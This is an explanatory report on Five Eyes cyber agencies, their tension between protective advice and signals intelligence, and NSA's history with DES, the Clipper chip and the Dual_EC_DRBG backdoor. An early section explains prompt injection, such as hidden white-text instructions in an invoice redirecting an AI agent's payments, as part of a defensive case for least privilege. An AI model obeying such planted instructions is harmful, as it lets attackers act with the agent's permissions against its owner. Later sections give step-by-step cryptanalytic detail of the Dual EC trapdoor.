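# Security and intelligence agencies as setters of AI safety norms

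## The agencies and their two missions

National cyber agencies write much of the government advice on computer security in the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Since 2023 they have extended this advice to artificial intelligence (AI). On 1 May 2026, six of these agencies released their first joint guidance on AI agents, according to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026), one of the six. In June 2026, a US executive order made the director of another of the six, the National Security Agency (NSA), responsible for deciding which AI models count as dangerously capable at hacking.

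Five of the six authors are signals intelligence agencies or are part of one. Signals intelligence is intelligence gained by intercepting communications or breaking into computer systems, so these organisations depend on weaknesses in other people's technology, while their advisory staff work to get weaknesses repaired. This conflict matters for AI safety advice mainly because readers cannot see the intelligence work. If a recommendation is vague, late or missing, they cannot tell whether the problem is hard or intelligence staff preferred it that way.

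"Safety" here mostly means security: stopping attackers from subverting AI systems or using them as weapons. But CISA also lists unpredicted behaviour and gaps in accountability among the risks of AI agents, and these are safety problems even when no attacker is present.

### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through software tools with little human intervention. A chatbot, by contrast, produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. If a firm uses an agent to pay its invoices, for example, the model reads the incoming mail and outputs a request for a supplier's record. The surrounding software fetches the record and adds it to the model's input. The model then chooses its next step, perhaps a payment order, which the software also carries out. This loop repeats until the job is done, possibly with no person looking at any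 step.

A language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. An attacker can therefore hide an instruction in an invoice, in white text on a white page, to change the supplier's bank account. Hiding instructions in material for a model to read and act on is called prompt injection. A successful injection against a chatbot mostly spoils an answer or leaks part of a conversation, but against an agent it lets the attacker do whatever the agent's permissions allow.

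Security engineers therefore emphasise least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. The invoice agent might be allowed to prepare payments but not send them. In its summary of the May guidance, CISA likewise tells organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. An agent with standing access to a ministry's mail would also be useful to a foreign intelligence service that took it over, so it matters who is giving the advice.

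### The six authors

| Author agency | Country | Parent body | The parent's tasks beyond protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | United States | Department of Defense | Signals intelligence; support for military cyber operations |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | United States | Department of Homeland Security | No signals intelligence task |
| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | United Kingdom | Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) | Interception of, and interference with, communications and equipment |
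| Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) | Australia | Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) | Foreign signals intelligence; offensive cyber operations |
| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Canada | Communications Security Establishment (CSE) | Foreign intelligence; "active" cyber operations |
| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | New Zealand | Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB) | Intelligence collection and analysis |

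NSA is the largest of these agencies and the only one that signs the advice with the same name it uses for spying. Its duty to collect intelligence comes from Executive Order 12333 of 1981. In NSA's 2012 summary of the order, the director gathers signals intelligence "including through clandestine means". The director is also National Manager for National Security Systems, responsible for protecting the government's classified and military networks. NSA's protective remit covers those networks and the defence industry, and its advice to everyone else is an extension of that remit.

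CISA is the exception because its statutory duties do not include collecting signals intelligence. Under the U.S. Code's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency*, its director reports to the Secretary of Homeland Security, works to secure federal information systems, and helps the owners of power grids, pipelines and other critical infrastructure when they ask. CISA may still receive and analyse intelligence from other agencies, and NSA and the Central Intelligence Agency may lend it staff.

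Britain's NCSC draws its powers from those of GCHQ, whose two functions Parliament set out in adjoining paragraphs of section 3 of the UK Government's *Intelligence Services Act 1994*. The first allows GCHQ to monitor, make use of or "interfere with" electromagnetic signals and the equipment that emits them, and to obtain information from encrypted material. The second allows it to advise on cryptography and the protection of information. Originally, this advice was for the armed forces, government and other organisations selected through a procedure set by the Prime Minister. Parliament later extended it to the general public, "in the United Kingdom or elsewhere", but left the function with GCHQ.

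Australia's arrangement is similar. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) is part of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD). *ASD's role in cyber security* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2024), a note for lawyers, describes ASD's work as foreign signals intelligence, cyber security and offensive cyber operations. ASD's functions under the Intelligence Services Act 2001 include intercepting foreign signals, disrupting cybercrime abroad, supporting military operations and giving security advice (Australian Government, 2026 compilation). The Act allows ASD to advise foreign persons and entities as well as Australian ones.

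A single sentence of the Government of Canada's *Communications Security Establishment Act* (2019) makes CSE both the national signals intelligence agency and the technical authority for cybersecurity. Its mandate has five parts, one of which is to "degrade, disrupt, influence, respond to or interfere with" foreign capabilities. Another clause, which may matter more for AI, lets CSE test products and software for vulnerabilities "in furtherance of its mandate", which means the whole mandate. The same test can therefore lead CSE to warn users or give it a way into someone's network. However, the act forbids CSE to direct its intelligence or cyber activities at Canadians or at anyone in Canada.

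New Zealand has gone furthest towards a written barrier between the missions. Under section 12 of the New Zealand Government's *Intelligence and Security Act 2017* (2017), GCSB may use information from cybersecurity work done without a special authorisation only for protective purposes and to report on threats to important networks. On a plain reading, this would cover what its staff learn from AI companies during such work. Staff are learning from these companies. In NCSC NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*, of June 2026, the centre reported that it was using frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and working with their providers. However, an authorisation under another part of the act can release the information for any other purpose, and the rule does not cover weaknesses that the intelligence side finds for itself.

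### One officer, two commands

NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, whom the Senate confirmed by 71 votes to 29 on 10 March 2026, also leads US Cyber Command, the military organisation that "conducts offensive and defensive cyber operations" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This arrangement, in which one person leads both organisations, is known in Washington as the dual hat. It is easy to confuse with the dual mission, which is one organisation's task of both protecting its own country's systems and collecting intelligence from other people's. Abolishing the dual hat would not change NSA's dual mission.

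The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Additional Prehearing Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd* contains Rudd's written defense, given before the confirmation, of having one person lead both Cyber Command and NSA. Rudd argued that the two organizations work in the same networks and that a single leader can set priorities, move quickly and protect sensitive sources. Two leaders could each concentrate on a narrower mission, Rudd acknowledged, but Rudd expected slower operations and diverging goals. Senators had counted four posts for Rudd to balance, including chief of the Central Security Service, which links NSA to the code-breaking units of the armed forces. Asked which post was most important, Rudd called them equally important, an understandable answer from a director but one that gives no guidance when the posts conflict.

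Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reports from unnamed sources that Rudd is also replacing NSA's directorates with centres for China, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, combat support and global intelligence, due to be fully working by January 2027. The sources expect NSA's elite hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, to go under global intelligence, apart from the defenders. The AI centre could serve either side. About a decade earlier, the agency tried to merge its offensive and defensive organisations in a reorganisation called NSA21, which current and former officials told Matishak they consider a failure. NSA has kept its dual mission throughout, but how far it separates attackers from defenders has varied a good deal.

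### The conflict

Suppose that NSA analysts find a flaw in a popular software package for building AI agents, and that a hospital in Ohio and a foreign army's procurement office both run it. If NSA tells the maker, the maker issues a repair that protects both. If NSA stays silent, it may be able to read the army's orders, but the hospital remains exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw, including criminals and rival services. Repairing only the American copies is rarely possible, because a public repair shows everyone where the flaw was. A weakness in widely used technology therefore creates a conflict between the half of the agency that protects systems and the half that collects intelligence.

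When armies used cipher machines of their own design, an agency could attack the enemy's machine and strengthen its own with little conflict between its two missions. That conflict grew as governments, companies and their adversaries came to buy the same commercial products, which now include AI models and agent software.

Rudd described both missions in answers to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. In one answer, Rudd said that NSA plays a key role in meeting the "significant challenge of ubiquitous encryption", meaning that so many foreign targets now encrypt their messages. In another, Rudd described NSA as the government's focal point for cryptography in national security systems, which it examines for weaknesses that foreigners could exploit. The answers are consistent as long as foreign targets and the government use different encryption.

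Governments use procedures called equities processes to decide whether to report each newly found security flaw or keep it for intelligence use. Advice is harder to police. An agency can, without lying, recommend an adequate defence when it knows of a stronger one, and overseers have no single decision to review.

### The case for one organisation

None of this settles whether the two missions should be separated, and a proposal to split NSA after 2013 was not adopted. The first argument for combining them is that people who break into systems for a living know which defences actually slow them down, while much of the security advice from people without that experience is customary rather than effective. The Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD's purpose* explicitly credits the directorate's "mastery of technology" for the soundness of its advice.

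An agency that intercepts a foreign service's communications may also learn which flaws that service is using before any victim does. Rudd told the senators that NSA was passing more foreign threat information to the defence industry, internet providers and AI companies. NSA's AI Security Center, which publishes guidance on protecting AI systems, combines the agency's AI research with its cybersecurity work and foreign intelligence. A warning that has to pass between two bureaucracies may also arrive after the attack. Paul Nakasone, who directed NSA from 2018 to 2024 and now sits on the board of OpenAI, noted that intruders in 2018 took hours to move from the first computer they entered to others on the network. Otto (2026), in *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*, gives the 2025 average as 29 minutes.

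Experts are also scarce, and ASD reports growing difficulty in recruiting them. According to figures Nakasone cited, half of the US government's national security workforce is over 50 and 13.5% could retire immediately. Separate agencies for the two missions would compete for the same few cryptographers, and a country the size of New Zealand might struggle to staff both.

A last argument for joint agencies is that the conflict between the two missions happens inside the agency, where some staff have the job of arguing that flaws should be fixed. An agency that only spied would find just as many flaws but have nobody whose career depended on fixing them.

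These are good arguments, though most of the testimony comes from people who have run such agencies or hope to. Separate agencies can share intelligence on real attacks, and the law on CISA provides for this as well as for borrowed staff, so the argument from intelligence supports close cooperation more than a single agency. The shortage of experts is a better reason to merge, especially in the smallest countries. Neither argument shows that a joint agency's advice is complete, since the agency has a motive to limit how much it shares of the knowledge that makes its advice worth reading.

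### How voluntary advice gains force

The May 2026 document is guidance, which is published advice that isn't binding by itself but may be taken up in contracts, audits and law. A standard is a specification that a recognised body, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has adopted and that products can be checked against. A law is binding whether or not anyone agrees with it. A norm is a looser expectation about good practice that people follow whether or not a law requires it.

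NSA does have binding powers, but their scope is narrow. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reports that under a presidential memorandum of June 2026 the director can issue emergency directives to agencies that run national security systems. A bank or a software company can ignore NSA's advice on AI agents without breaking any rule, though doing so will often be expensive.

Procurement is the quickest way to spread the agencies' advice. A government that buys software can write the advice into its contracts, and suppliers rarely maintain a less secure version for other customers. Since 2014, Britain has required suppliers on certain contracts to hold Cyber Essentials, a basic security certificate backed by the NCSC. Australia made ASD's "Essential Eight", a list of recommended defences, compulsory for its own departments.

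Auditors need something to audit against, and a document that carries the names of six agencies from five governments is hard to dispute. The advice on AI agents suits this use because it recommends fitting agents into the cybersecurity frameworks that organisations already follow and auditors already check. Insurers similarly turn recommendations into questions on an application form, and a wrong answer can raise the premium or defeat a claim.

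Negligence law works more slowly. A person who sues over a data breach generally has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and courts look to published advice as evidence of what reasonable care was. They can find that a precaution was required even if most of the industry had not adopted it. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held a tug company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, although few tug owners had fitted them. A company whose AI agent emptied a customer's account would be in a weak position if it had ignored official guidance to limit the agent's access. Following the guidance would help its defence but not guarantee that it succeeded.

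All these routes pass on the omissions in an agency's guidance as well as its recommendations. If the guidance leaves out a precaution, no contract copies it, no auditor asks for it, and a defendant can point to its absence. Guidance has even more influence when it is adopted as a technical standard, because manufacturers then build its choices into products that people rely on every day without having heard of the agency.

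## DES and the Clipper chip: NSA in civilian encryption, 1973 to 2000

In the 1970s NSA helped write a civilian encryption standard that banks were still using more than twenty years later. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), which Congress renamed NIST in 1988, asked industry for a cipher to protect the government's unclassified computer data. A cipher is a procedure for scrambling messages with a key, in this case a string of ones and zeros. NBS had little expertise in encryption, so it asked NSA to judge the entries. The result was the Data Encryption Standard (DES) of 1977.

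The first entries were disappointing. But IBM already had a cipher called Lucifer, which it had supplied to Lloyds Bank in London for cash machines, and an IBM team under Walter Tuchman was revising it for general use. NSA gave Tuchman a security clearance and worked with IBM on the revision, according to the agency's own top secret history of the period, later declassified in part.

NSA staff had disagreed about whether to help at all. A good public cipher could spread to foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists, whose messages NSA wanted to read. But NSA had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was intercepting the telephone calls of US government offices and defence firms on a large scale. The agency decided in favour of protection, and staff turned to limiting the damage to intelligence. One influential standard might drive out competing ciphers and leave NSA fewer to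 deal with. Staff also asked whether the standard could resist everything except a massive search through the keys and yet be "weak enough to still permit an attack of some nature".

### The shorter key

In a brute-force attack, the attacker tries every key until one works. The only defence is to have too many keys to try, and each added bit doubles the number of keys. IBM's design had a 64-bit key. According to NSA's history, the agency pressed for 48 bits and the two sides compromised on 56, which cut the number of keys by a factor of 256.

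Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two cryptographers at Stanford, objected almost immediately. In *Foreword to Cracking DES*, Diffie (1998) recalled seeing NSA's dilemma even before the design came out. NSA would not want a standard it couldn't read, but would get "a terrible black eye" if it endorsed a weak one and somebody noticed. When NBS published the proposal in March 1975, Diffie thought the basic system might be sound but had too few keys. He first estimated that a $650 million machine could break DES in a week. With Hellman's help, he lowered the estimate to a $20 million machine that could do it in a day.

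A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, or about 7.2 × 10^16, so the one-day machine would have had to test some 830 billion keys a second. At a workshop in August 1976, NBS officials said that a search would take 17,000 years on their existing machinery. That estimate did not address Diffie and Hellman's proposal, which was for a machine built only to search for keys. Most of the participants thought that such a machine would cost $10 million to $12 million and take between six months and ten years to complete a full search.

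The dispute reached Congress, where staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence interviewed the people involved and read more than 200 pages of documents. The committee's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) cleared NSA of tampering with the design. It found that NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" and that IBM had made all the pertinent decisions. These findings are hard to fault factually, but the summary did not mention that NSA had wanted a 48-bit key. A reader in 1978 could take the shorter key for a technical judgment, whereas NSA's classified history places it in a discussion of how to limit the harm to intelligence.

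The committee also reported that most of the scientists it consulted expected DES to be adequate for five to ten years. They were probably right, but people used it for much longer. NSA proposed a more sophisticated replacement in 1987, but the banks, which had spent heavily on DES equipment, asked to keep it.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, settled the argument about cost by building a key-search machine for less than $250,000. It connected an ordinary personal computer to a large array of custom chips, and EFF called it the first unclassified hardware for the job. Rambus, a chip company, gives its speed as more than 92 billion keys a second, and EFF as more than 88 billion. At 90 billion a second, trying every key takes about 800,000 seconds, or nine days. The machine won a public contest in 56 hours after trying about a quarter of the keys,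 whereas an average search covers half. At the same speed, trying every key would have taken 52 minutes for the 48-bit length that NSA wanted and about six and a half years for IBM's original 64 bits.

### The unexplained tables

The other change was to the S-boxes, the substitution tables at the centre of DES. The cipher splits a 64-bit block of the message into two halves and mixes them over sixteen rounds. In each round it combines one half with part of the key, feeds the result into eight S-boxes, and adds their output to the other half. Each S-box uses a table of 64 entries to turn six bits into four. All the other steps are linear, so without the S-boxes an attacker could write the cipher as simple equations and solve for the key. Resistance to any attack cleverer than brute force therefore depends largely on the numbers in the S-boxes.

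Nobody explained how the designers had chosen those numbers. When outside experts complained, IBM replied that NSA's tests had turned up sensitive information and that NSA had asked it not to discuss this publicly, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. Critics suspected a backdoor, a deliberate hidden weakness that would let NSA read the traffic. The committee found that NSA had only "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes, but this did little to reassure the critics, who still could not see the reasons for the design.

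Two Israeli cryptographers provided the first good public evidence about fifteen years after the tables appeared. Biham and Shamir, in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, described an attack that encrypts pairs of messages with a chosen difference between them and follows this difference through the cipher. Suppose that a and b are the two inputs to an S-box before the cipher adds the key bits k. Write ⊕ for "exclusive or", the operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. After the key has gone in, the difference is

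(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b.

The unknown key cancels out, so an attacker knows the difference that enters the S-box and, if the table is uneven, can make a good guess at the difference that comes out. A long enough run of correct guesses reveals bits of the key. The attack took a few minutes on a personal computer against DES reduced to eight rounds. It was impractical against the full sixteen, which was surprising because the cipher's designers were assumed not to have known about the attack.

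IBM's designers had known about differential cryptanalysis since 1974. Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the S-boxes at IBM, published the design rules twenty years later. Under one rule, for any difference between two inputs to an S-box, at most 8 of the 32 possible input pairs could give the same output difference, so a guess at one S-box is right at most one time in four. Other rules spread each difference over several S-boxes, so that an attacker has to be right about many of them. The best pattern Biham and Shamir could use holds for two rounds with a probability of 35/8,192, or about 1 in 234. Their attack needs it to hold six times in succession, over twelve rounds, and the probability of that is about 1 in 1.6 × 10^14. The attacker therefore has to get the victim's machine to encrypt roughly that many chosen messages, more than a million gigabytes of text.

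*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) also explains why the team kept its design rules secret. After discussions with NSA, the team decided that publishing them would reveal a technique that worked against many other ciphers, and that the United States would lose an advantage over other countries. So the secrecy protected NSA's intelligence work and was not hiding a flaw in DES. But it also left other designers unaware of the technique. The Japanese telephone company NTT designed a cipher called FEAL without this knowledge, and researchers used the same kind of attack to break versions of it between 1988 and 1990.

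Coppersmith had a reason to defend DES, but anyone can check the published rules against the tables, and Biham and Shamir's results support his account. How much credit NSA deserves is less clear. NSA's history describes the agency working closely with IBM to strengthen the tables, while Coppersmith writes mainly about IBM's own knowledge and technical advice from NSA. The designers also did not foresee everything. Linear cryptanalysis, a later method, needs less text than Biham and Shamir's attack, and Coppersmith could not recall the team having the rule that would have best protected against it.

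NSA thus weakened one part of DES and helped to strengthen another. Outsiders could see at once that the key was short, but for some fifteen years they could not tell whether the S-boxes weakened the cipher or strengthened it, and many guessed wrong. Distrusting everything NSA had touched would not have helped them much. A bank that encrypted its messages several times under different keys would have gained security, but one that replaced the S-boxes with random tables would probably have lost it.

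### Who writes civilian standards

Outsiders could test DES only because cryptography had become a subject of open research, which NSA had tried to restrain. According to NSA's history, senior staff presented their director, Bobby Inman, with options in the late 1970s. One faction wanted to do nothing because any public discussion might prompt foreign governments to buy better cipher machines. Inman first sought a law that would have let a new board restrict publications for up to five years, with prison for offenders. Congress showed no interest, and NSA settled for a voluntary review of papers before publication. The reviewers asked for very few changes.

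In 1984 President Reagan issued a directive, NSDD-145, that greatly enlarged NSA's role in civilian computer security. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, quotes a memo by Clinton Brooks, an assistant to the NSA director, on its page *Computer Security Act of 1987*. Brooks wrote that NSA had "engineered" the directive, which made the NSA director responsible for the security of all US information systems and removed NBS from the work.

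U.S. Congress' *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988) gave NBS back the work of writing standards for federal systems that held sensitive but unclassified information. NBS was also to study those systems' vulnerabilities and find affordable ways to protect them, while NSA kept responsibility for classified systems. The bill's statement of purpose, at the start of the text in the House Committee on Science, Space and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987*, has NBS draw on NSA's technical advice and assistance "where appropriate".

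This division of work gave NIST the authority but not the cryptographers. Ten years earlier, the Senate inquiry had noted that the National Science Foundation, which funds academic research, regarded NSA as the only part of government with competent expertise in cryptography. The law did not stop NIST from issuing a standard designed entirely by NSA, and within a few years NIST did so.

### The Clipper chip

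In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted ordinary phone calls with DES. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze 2011) recounts that officials worried criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and that NSA hurriedly designed a replacement, the Clipper chip. The government announced the chip in April 1993. AT&T agreed to put it in the phone device, the government promised to buy many of these devices at over $1,000 each, and the DES version soon disappeared from the market.

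Clipper used a secret NSA cipher called Skipjack. Its 80-bit key allowed about 17 million times as many keys as DES, so it protected much better against everyone except the US government, which could gain access through key escrow, the deposit of keys with a third party. Each chip had its own permanent key, which was split between two escrow agencies so that neither share was useful without the other.

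At the start of a call, the two devices agreed on a session key for that conversation. The chip then sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the chip's serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted with the chip's permanent key (80 bits), and a checksum (16 bits). Another key, common to all the chips, encrypted the whole block. Police tapping the line would decrypt the block, send the serial number to the two agencies, combine the shares and recover the session key. To stop users from leaving the block out, the receiving chip refused to decrypt anything until it had a block with a valid checksum.

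The government announced the escrow feature publicly, so it was not a backdoor in the usual sense. The cipher, Skipjack, was secret, and many people objected that they could not evaluate it. NIST nevertheless approved the system as a voluntary federal standard in February 1994. According to NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), nearly all of the 298 comments from industry and individuals were opposed, though EFF had collected and forwarded 225 of them. NIST replied that independent experts had examined Skipjack and that it had no trap doors. It also said that the cipher had to stay secret because people could otherwise build devices that used Skipjack without the escrow feature.

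Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found that users could evade police access with the government's own hardware. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could feed random blocks to a chip until it accepted one, which took about that many attempts. The chip at the other end would accept the same block. Both parties would then have the full strength of Skipjack, and police who decrypted the block would find nonsense. The checksum depended on the session key, so the user had to repeat the search for every new session.

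NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, issued in June 1994, pointed out that the trick did not expose anyone's messages, that its 28-minute delay made it useless for telephone calls, and that criminals could more easily buy a different device. NIST added that government researchers had known that users could defeat the access feature and had accepted this. These are fair points, but they greatly weaken the argument that Skipjack had to be secret to prevent its use without escrow. To its credit, NSA had given Blaze the card he needed for the experiments and had agreed in advance to let the results be public.

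Clipper would probably have failed even without Blaze's discovery. It required special hardware when software could encrypt at almost no cost, and a database of everyone's keys would have been a tempting target for thieves and foreign spies. The government did have a strong incentive to offer manufacturers, because US law treated encryption as a munition and Clipper would let them export strong encryption freely. Even so, Blaze recalls that AT&T was the only company that ever made a full product with the system. By the end of the decade the government had relaxed the export rules and given up on escrow.

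### An open competition

DES still needed a successor, and NIST chose one by public contest between 1997 and 2000. It published the criteria for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) before anyone entered, with security first and then cost and ease of implementation. Designers had to explain their choices, and anyone could attack the entries. Fifteen ciphers qualified in 1998. Cryptographers found an attack on one of them, Deutsche Telekom's Magenta, at the conference where its designers presented it. NIST narrowed the field to five and in October 2000 picked Rijndael, by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. Its shortest key has 128 bits, and EFF's machine would have needed about 10^20 years to try every possible key of that length.

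Rijndael also has an S-box, but its designers published the formula that generates it and their reasons for choosing that formula, which included resistance to differential and linear cryptanalysis. Anyone can recompute all 256 entries. This leaves much less room for a hidden weakness than an unexplained table does.

NSA advised on the contest and tested how well the AES finalists ran in hardware. An open contest could not force it to reveal an attack that only it knew, and it had known of one in 1974. But by the late 1990s there were far more skilled cryptographers outside government who could find such attacks themselves. Parts of NSA also wanted civilian systems to be secure. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) credits the agency's defensive side with years of quiet work on the security of domestic communications, starting shortly before NSA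 accepted looser export rules in the late 1990s. In 2003 the US government approved AES for classified information, which gave NSA a direct interest in its strength. A cipher's security also depends on the randomness of its keys, but NIST held no such contest for random number generators, and one of those it later adopted, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from NSA.

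## The Dual_EC_DRBG random number generator, 2004 to 2015

Computers need unpredictable numbers to make keys that nobody can guess, but a program given the same input always produces the same output. Computers therefore usually collect a little physical randomness, such as the timing of keystrokes, and feed it to a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm that stretches it into as many random-looking numbers as they need. The generator carries an internal number, called its state, from one step to the next. Anyone who learns the state can calculate all later output.

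Some of a random number generator's output is public. When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers first send each other random numbers that anyone monitoring the connection can read. They then use more numbers from their generators to make secret keys. A good generator must therefore reveal nothing about its internal state to someone who sees part of its output. Few programmers can judge whether a generator meets this requirement, so most choose one from a standard. NIST published such a standard, Special Publication 800-90, in June 2006. One of its four generators was NSA's Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC.

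### The algorithm and its trapdoor

The "EC" stands for elliptic curve. In cryptography, this is a set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation of the form

y² = x³ + ax + b,

where all the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime number. A fixed rule adds two points to give a third. If s is a whole number, sP means the point P added to itself s times. A computer can calculate sP quickly even when s is 256 bits long, but working back from P and sP to s was far beyond any method known at the time.

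Dual EC has two fixed points, P and Q, which are printed in the standard. Its state is a 256-bit number s. If x(…) means "the x-coordinate of", each step calculates a new state s′ and then an output r:

s′ = x(sP)

r = x(s′Q)

The generator drops the top 16 bits of r and outputs the other 240 (30 bytes). To produce more output, it repeats the step starting from s′.

On this curve P is always some multiple of Q, so there is a number d for which P = dQ. Whoever creates the points can easily know d, by picking a secret d first and calculating one point from the other. Everyone else has to solve the backward problem. Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, a short talk at a cryptography conference in August 2007, showed what a person who knows d can do with one block of output:

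1. Try all 2^16, or 65,536, possible values of the 16 missing bits. One of them restores the full r.
2. Put each candidate into the curve equation as x and solve for y. About half have no solution, which leaves about 2^15, or 32,768. The others have two solutions, y and −y, but both lead to the same result, so the attacker keeps one. Among the resulting points is R = s′Q, or its mirror image.
3. Multiply each point by d. For the right one, dR = d(s′Q) = s′(dQ) = s′P.
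4. Take the x-coordinate. Since x(s′P) is how the generator calculates its next state, the attacker now has that state.
5. Use each candidate state to predict the next output, and discard those that predict it wrongly.

The attacker has to solve the equation about 65,000 times, multiply about 33,000 points by d, and do a similar amount of work to check the results. A laptop can do this almost at once. Shumow and Ferguson, who worked at Microsoft, tested the attack with their own Q, for which they knew d. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state.

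Testing the output cannot reveal whether somebody knows d, because the output looks the same either way to anyone who doesn't. The designers could easily have closed the trapdoor. They could have calculated Q from a published text, using a method that left nobody knowing d. Or they could have dropped half the bits of each output instead of 16, as Shumow and Ferguson suggested, which would have left an attacker with 2^128 possibilities to try.

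### Into the standards

Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, traced the algorithm's route through three standards bodies. In 2003 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had a well-advanced draft standard for random number generators that did not include Dual EC, and 19 of the 24 voting countries had approved it. The United States objected to the whole draft and attached a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC and its elliptic-curve points. ISO's final 2005 standard included both. Meanwhile, NIST was preparing its own version in parallel with the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), with essentially the same text.

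NSA employees attended a NIST workshop in July 2004 but left the presentation of Dual EC to Don Johnson of Entrust, a security company. None of the workshop papers named a designer. The algorithm was obviously very slow, and in the slides Johnson justified this by its "increased assurance". That October John Kelsey, one of the standard's two NIST authors, asked Johnson by email where Q had come from. Johnson answered that Q was in essence "the public key for some random private key". That private key is the secret that opens the trapdoor. Johnson added that Q could also have come from a public procedure, but that "NSA kyboshed this idea" and Johnson was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey later wrote about missing the significance of this at the time.

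By January 2005, two cryptographers at Certicom, a Canadian company, had described the trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG in a patent application that covered ways to use it and to avoid it. The US patent office sent the application to the Department of Defense, which did not ask for secrecy. The application went online in July 2006, but hardly anyone noticed it until the end of 2013.

Kelsey recalled that Ferguson had also reported the attack to the ANSI group in 2005, two years before the public talk. NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way", that it wanted existing devices with those points to be able to pass certification, and that other users could reasonably generate their own. NIST responded by adding an appendix on how to generate new points, but advised against doing so. It also kept a rule that products seeking certification under FIPS 140-2, the federal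 standard for cryptographic equipment, could use only the listed points. A company that wanted to sell certified Dual EC products to the government therefore had to use NSA's points.

Researchers also warned publicly about the generator. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, showed that its output was biased, with some patterns appearing more often than they should. Two researchers in Eindhoven improved on this result in May and called the generator insecure. The obvious remedy was to release far fewer bits at each step, which would also have closed the trapdoor. NIST published the standard in June without reducing the bias.

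A revision in March 2007 made the trapdoor more useful. Users could mix extra input, such as the time, into the state before each request for numbers. In the 2006 version, this input altered s′ before the generator multiplied it by P, so an attacker who had worked out s′P often could not use it. The 2007 version updated the state once more at the end of each request, so the attacker could calculate the updated state and only had to guess the extra input. The official reason for the change was to protect earlier output if someone stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues point out that mixing in the new input before that update would have been simpler and given the same protection without helping the attacker.

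Shumow and Ferguson took care in their talk not to accuse NIST of planting anything. Bruce Schneier was blunter in his November 2007 essay *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, advising readers not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. NIST wrote to Schneier that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers or ever would have them, and it left the algorithm in the standard. Most academic cryptographers then assumed that no one would use Dual EC.

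### Bullrun and the RSA contract

On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica reported on secret documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described Bullrun, NSA's programme for defeating internet encryption, and the related SIGINT (signals intelligence) Enabling Project. *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2014) puts the project's budget at $250 million a year. The project's methods included inserting vulnerabilities into commercial products and influencing standards.

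The *New York Times* did not name Dual EC, but only Dual EC fits its description of a 2006 NIST standard with a fatal weakness that two Microsoft cryptographers had discovered in 2007. According to the newspaper, classified memos appeared to confirm that NSA had engineered the weakness. NSA had privately called its push for international adoption of the standard "a challenge in finesse".

NIST's records listed Dual EC in dozens of commercial software libraries, the ready-made packages that programmers build into their products. It was the default in BSAFE, a library from the company RSA Security. In *Secret Contract Tied NSA and Security Industry Pioneer*, a Reuters report, Menn (2013) cited two sources familiar with the contract who said that RSA had received $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default. This was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned in the previous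 year. RSA adopted the algorithm before NIST approved it, and an official told Menn that NSA then used the algorithm's early adoption inside the government to argue for approval. In the 1990s, RSA had campaigned against the Clipper chip with posters of a sinking ship.

RSA told Reuters that "under no circumstances does RSA design or enable any back doors". In another statement that month, quoted by ASIS International (2014), it denied ever entering a contract "with the intention of weakening RSA's products". Art Coviello, its executive chairman, said in February 2014 that RSA's encryption customers were increasingly the federal government and its suppliers, and that the default had allowed RSA to meet certification requirements. These statements may well be true, but RSA did not deny the payment in any of them. Several people who had worked at RSA told Menn that officials had presented the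 formula as an advance and misled the company. That is a reasonable excuse for RSA's conduct in 2006, but a poor one for keeping the default for six years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk.

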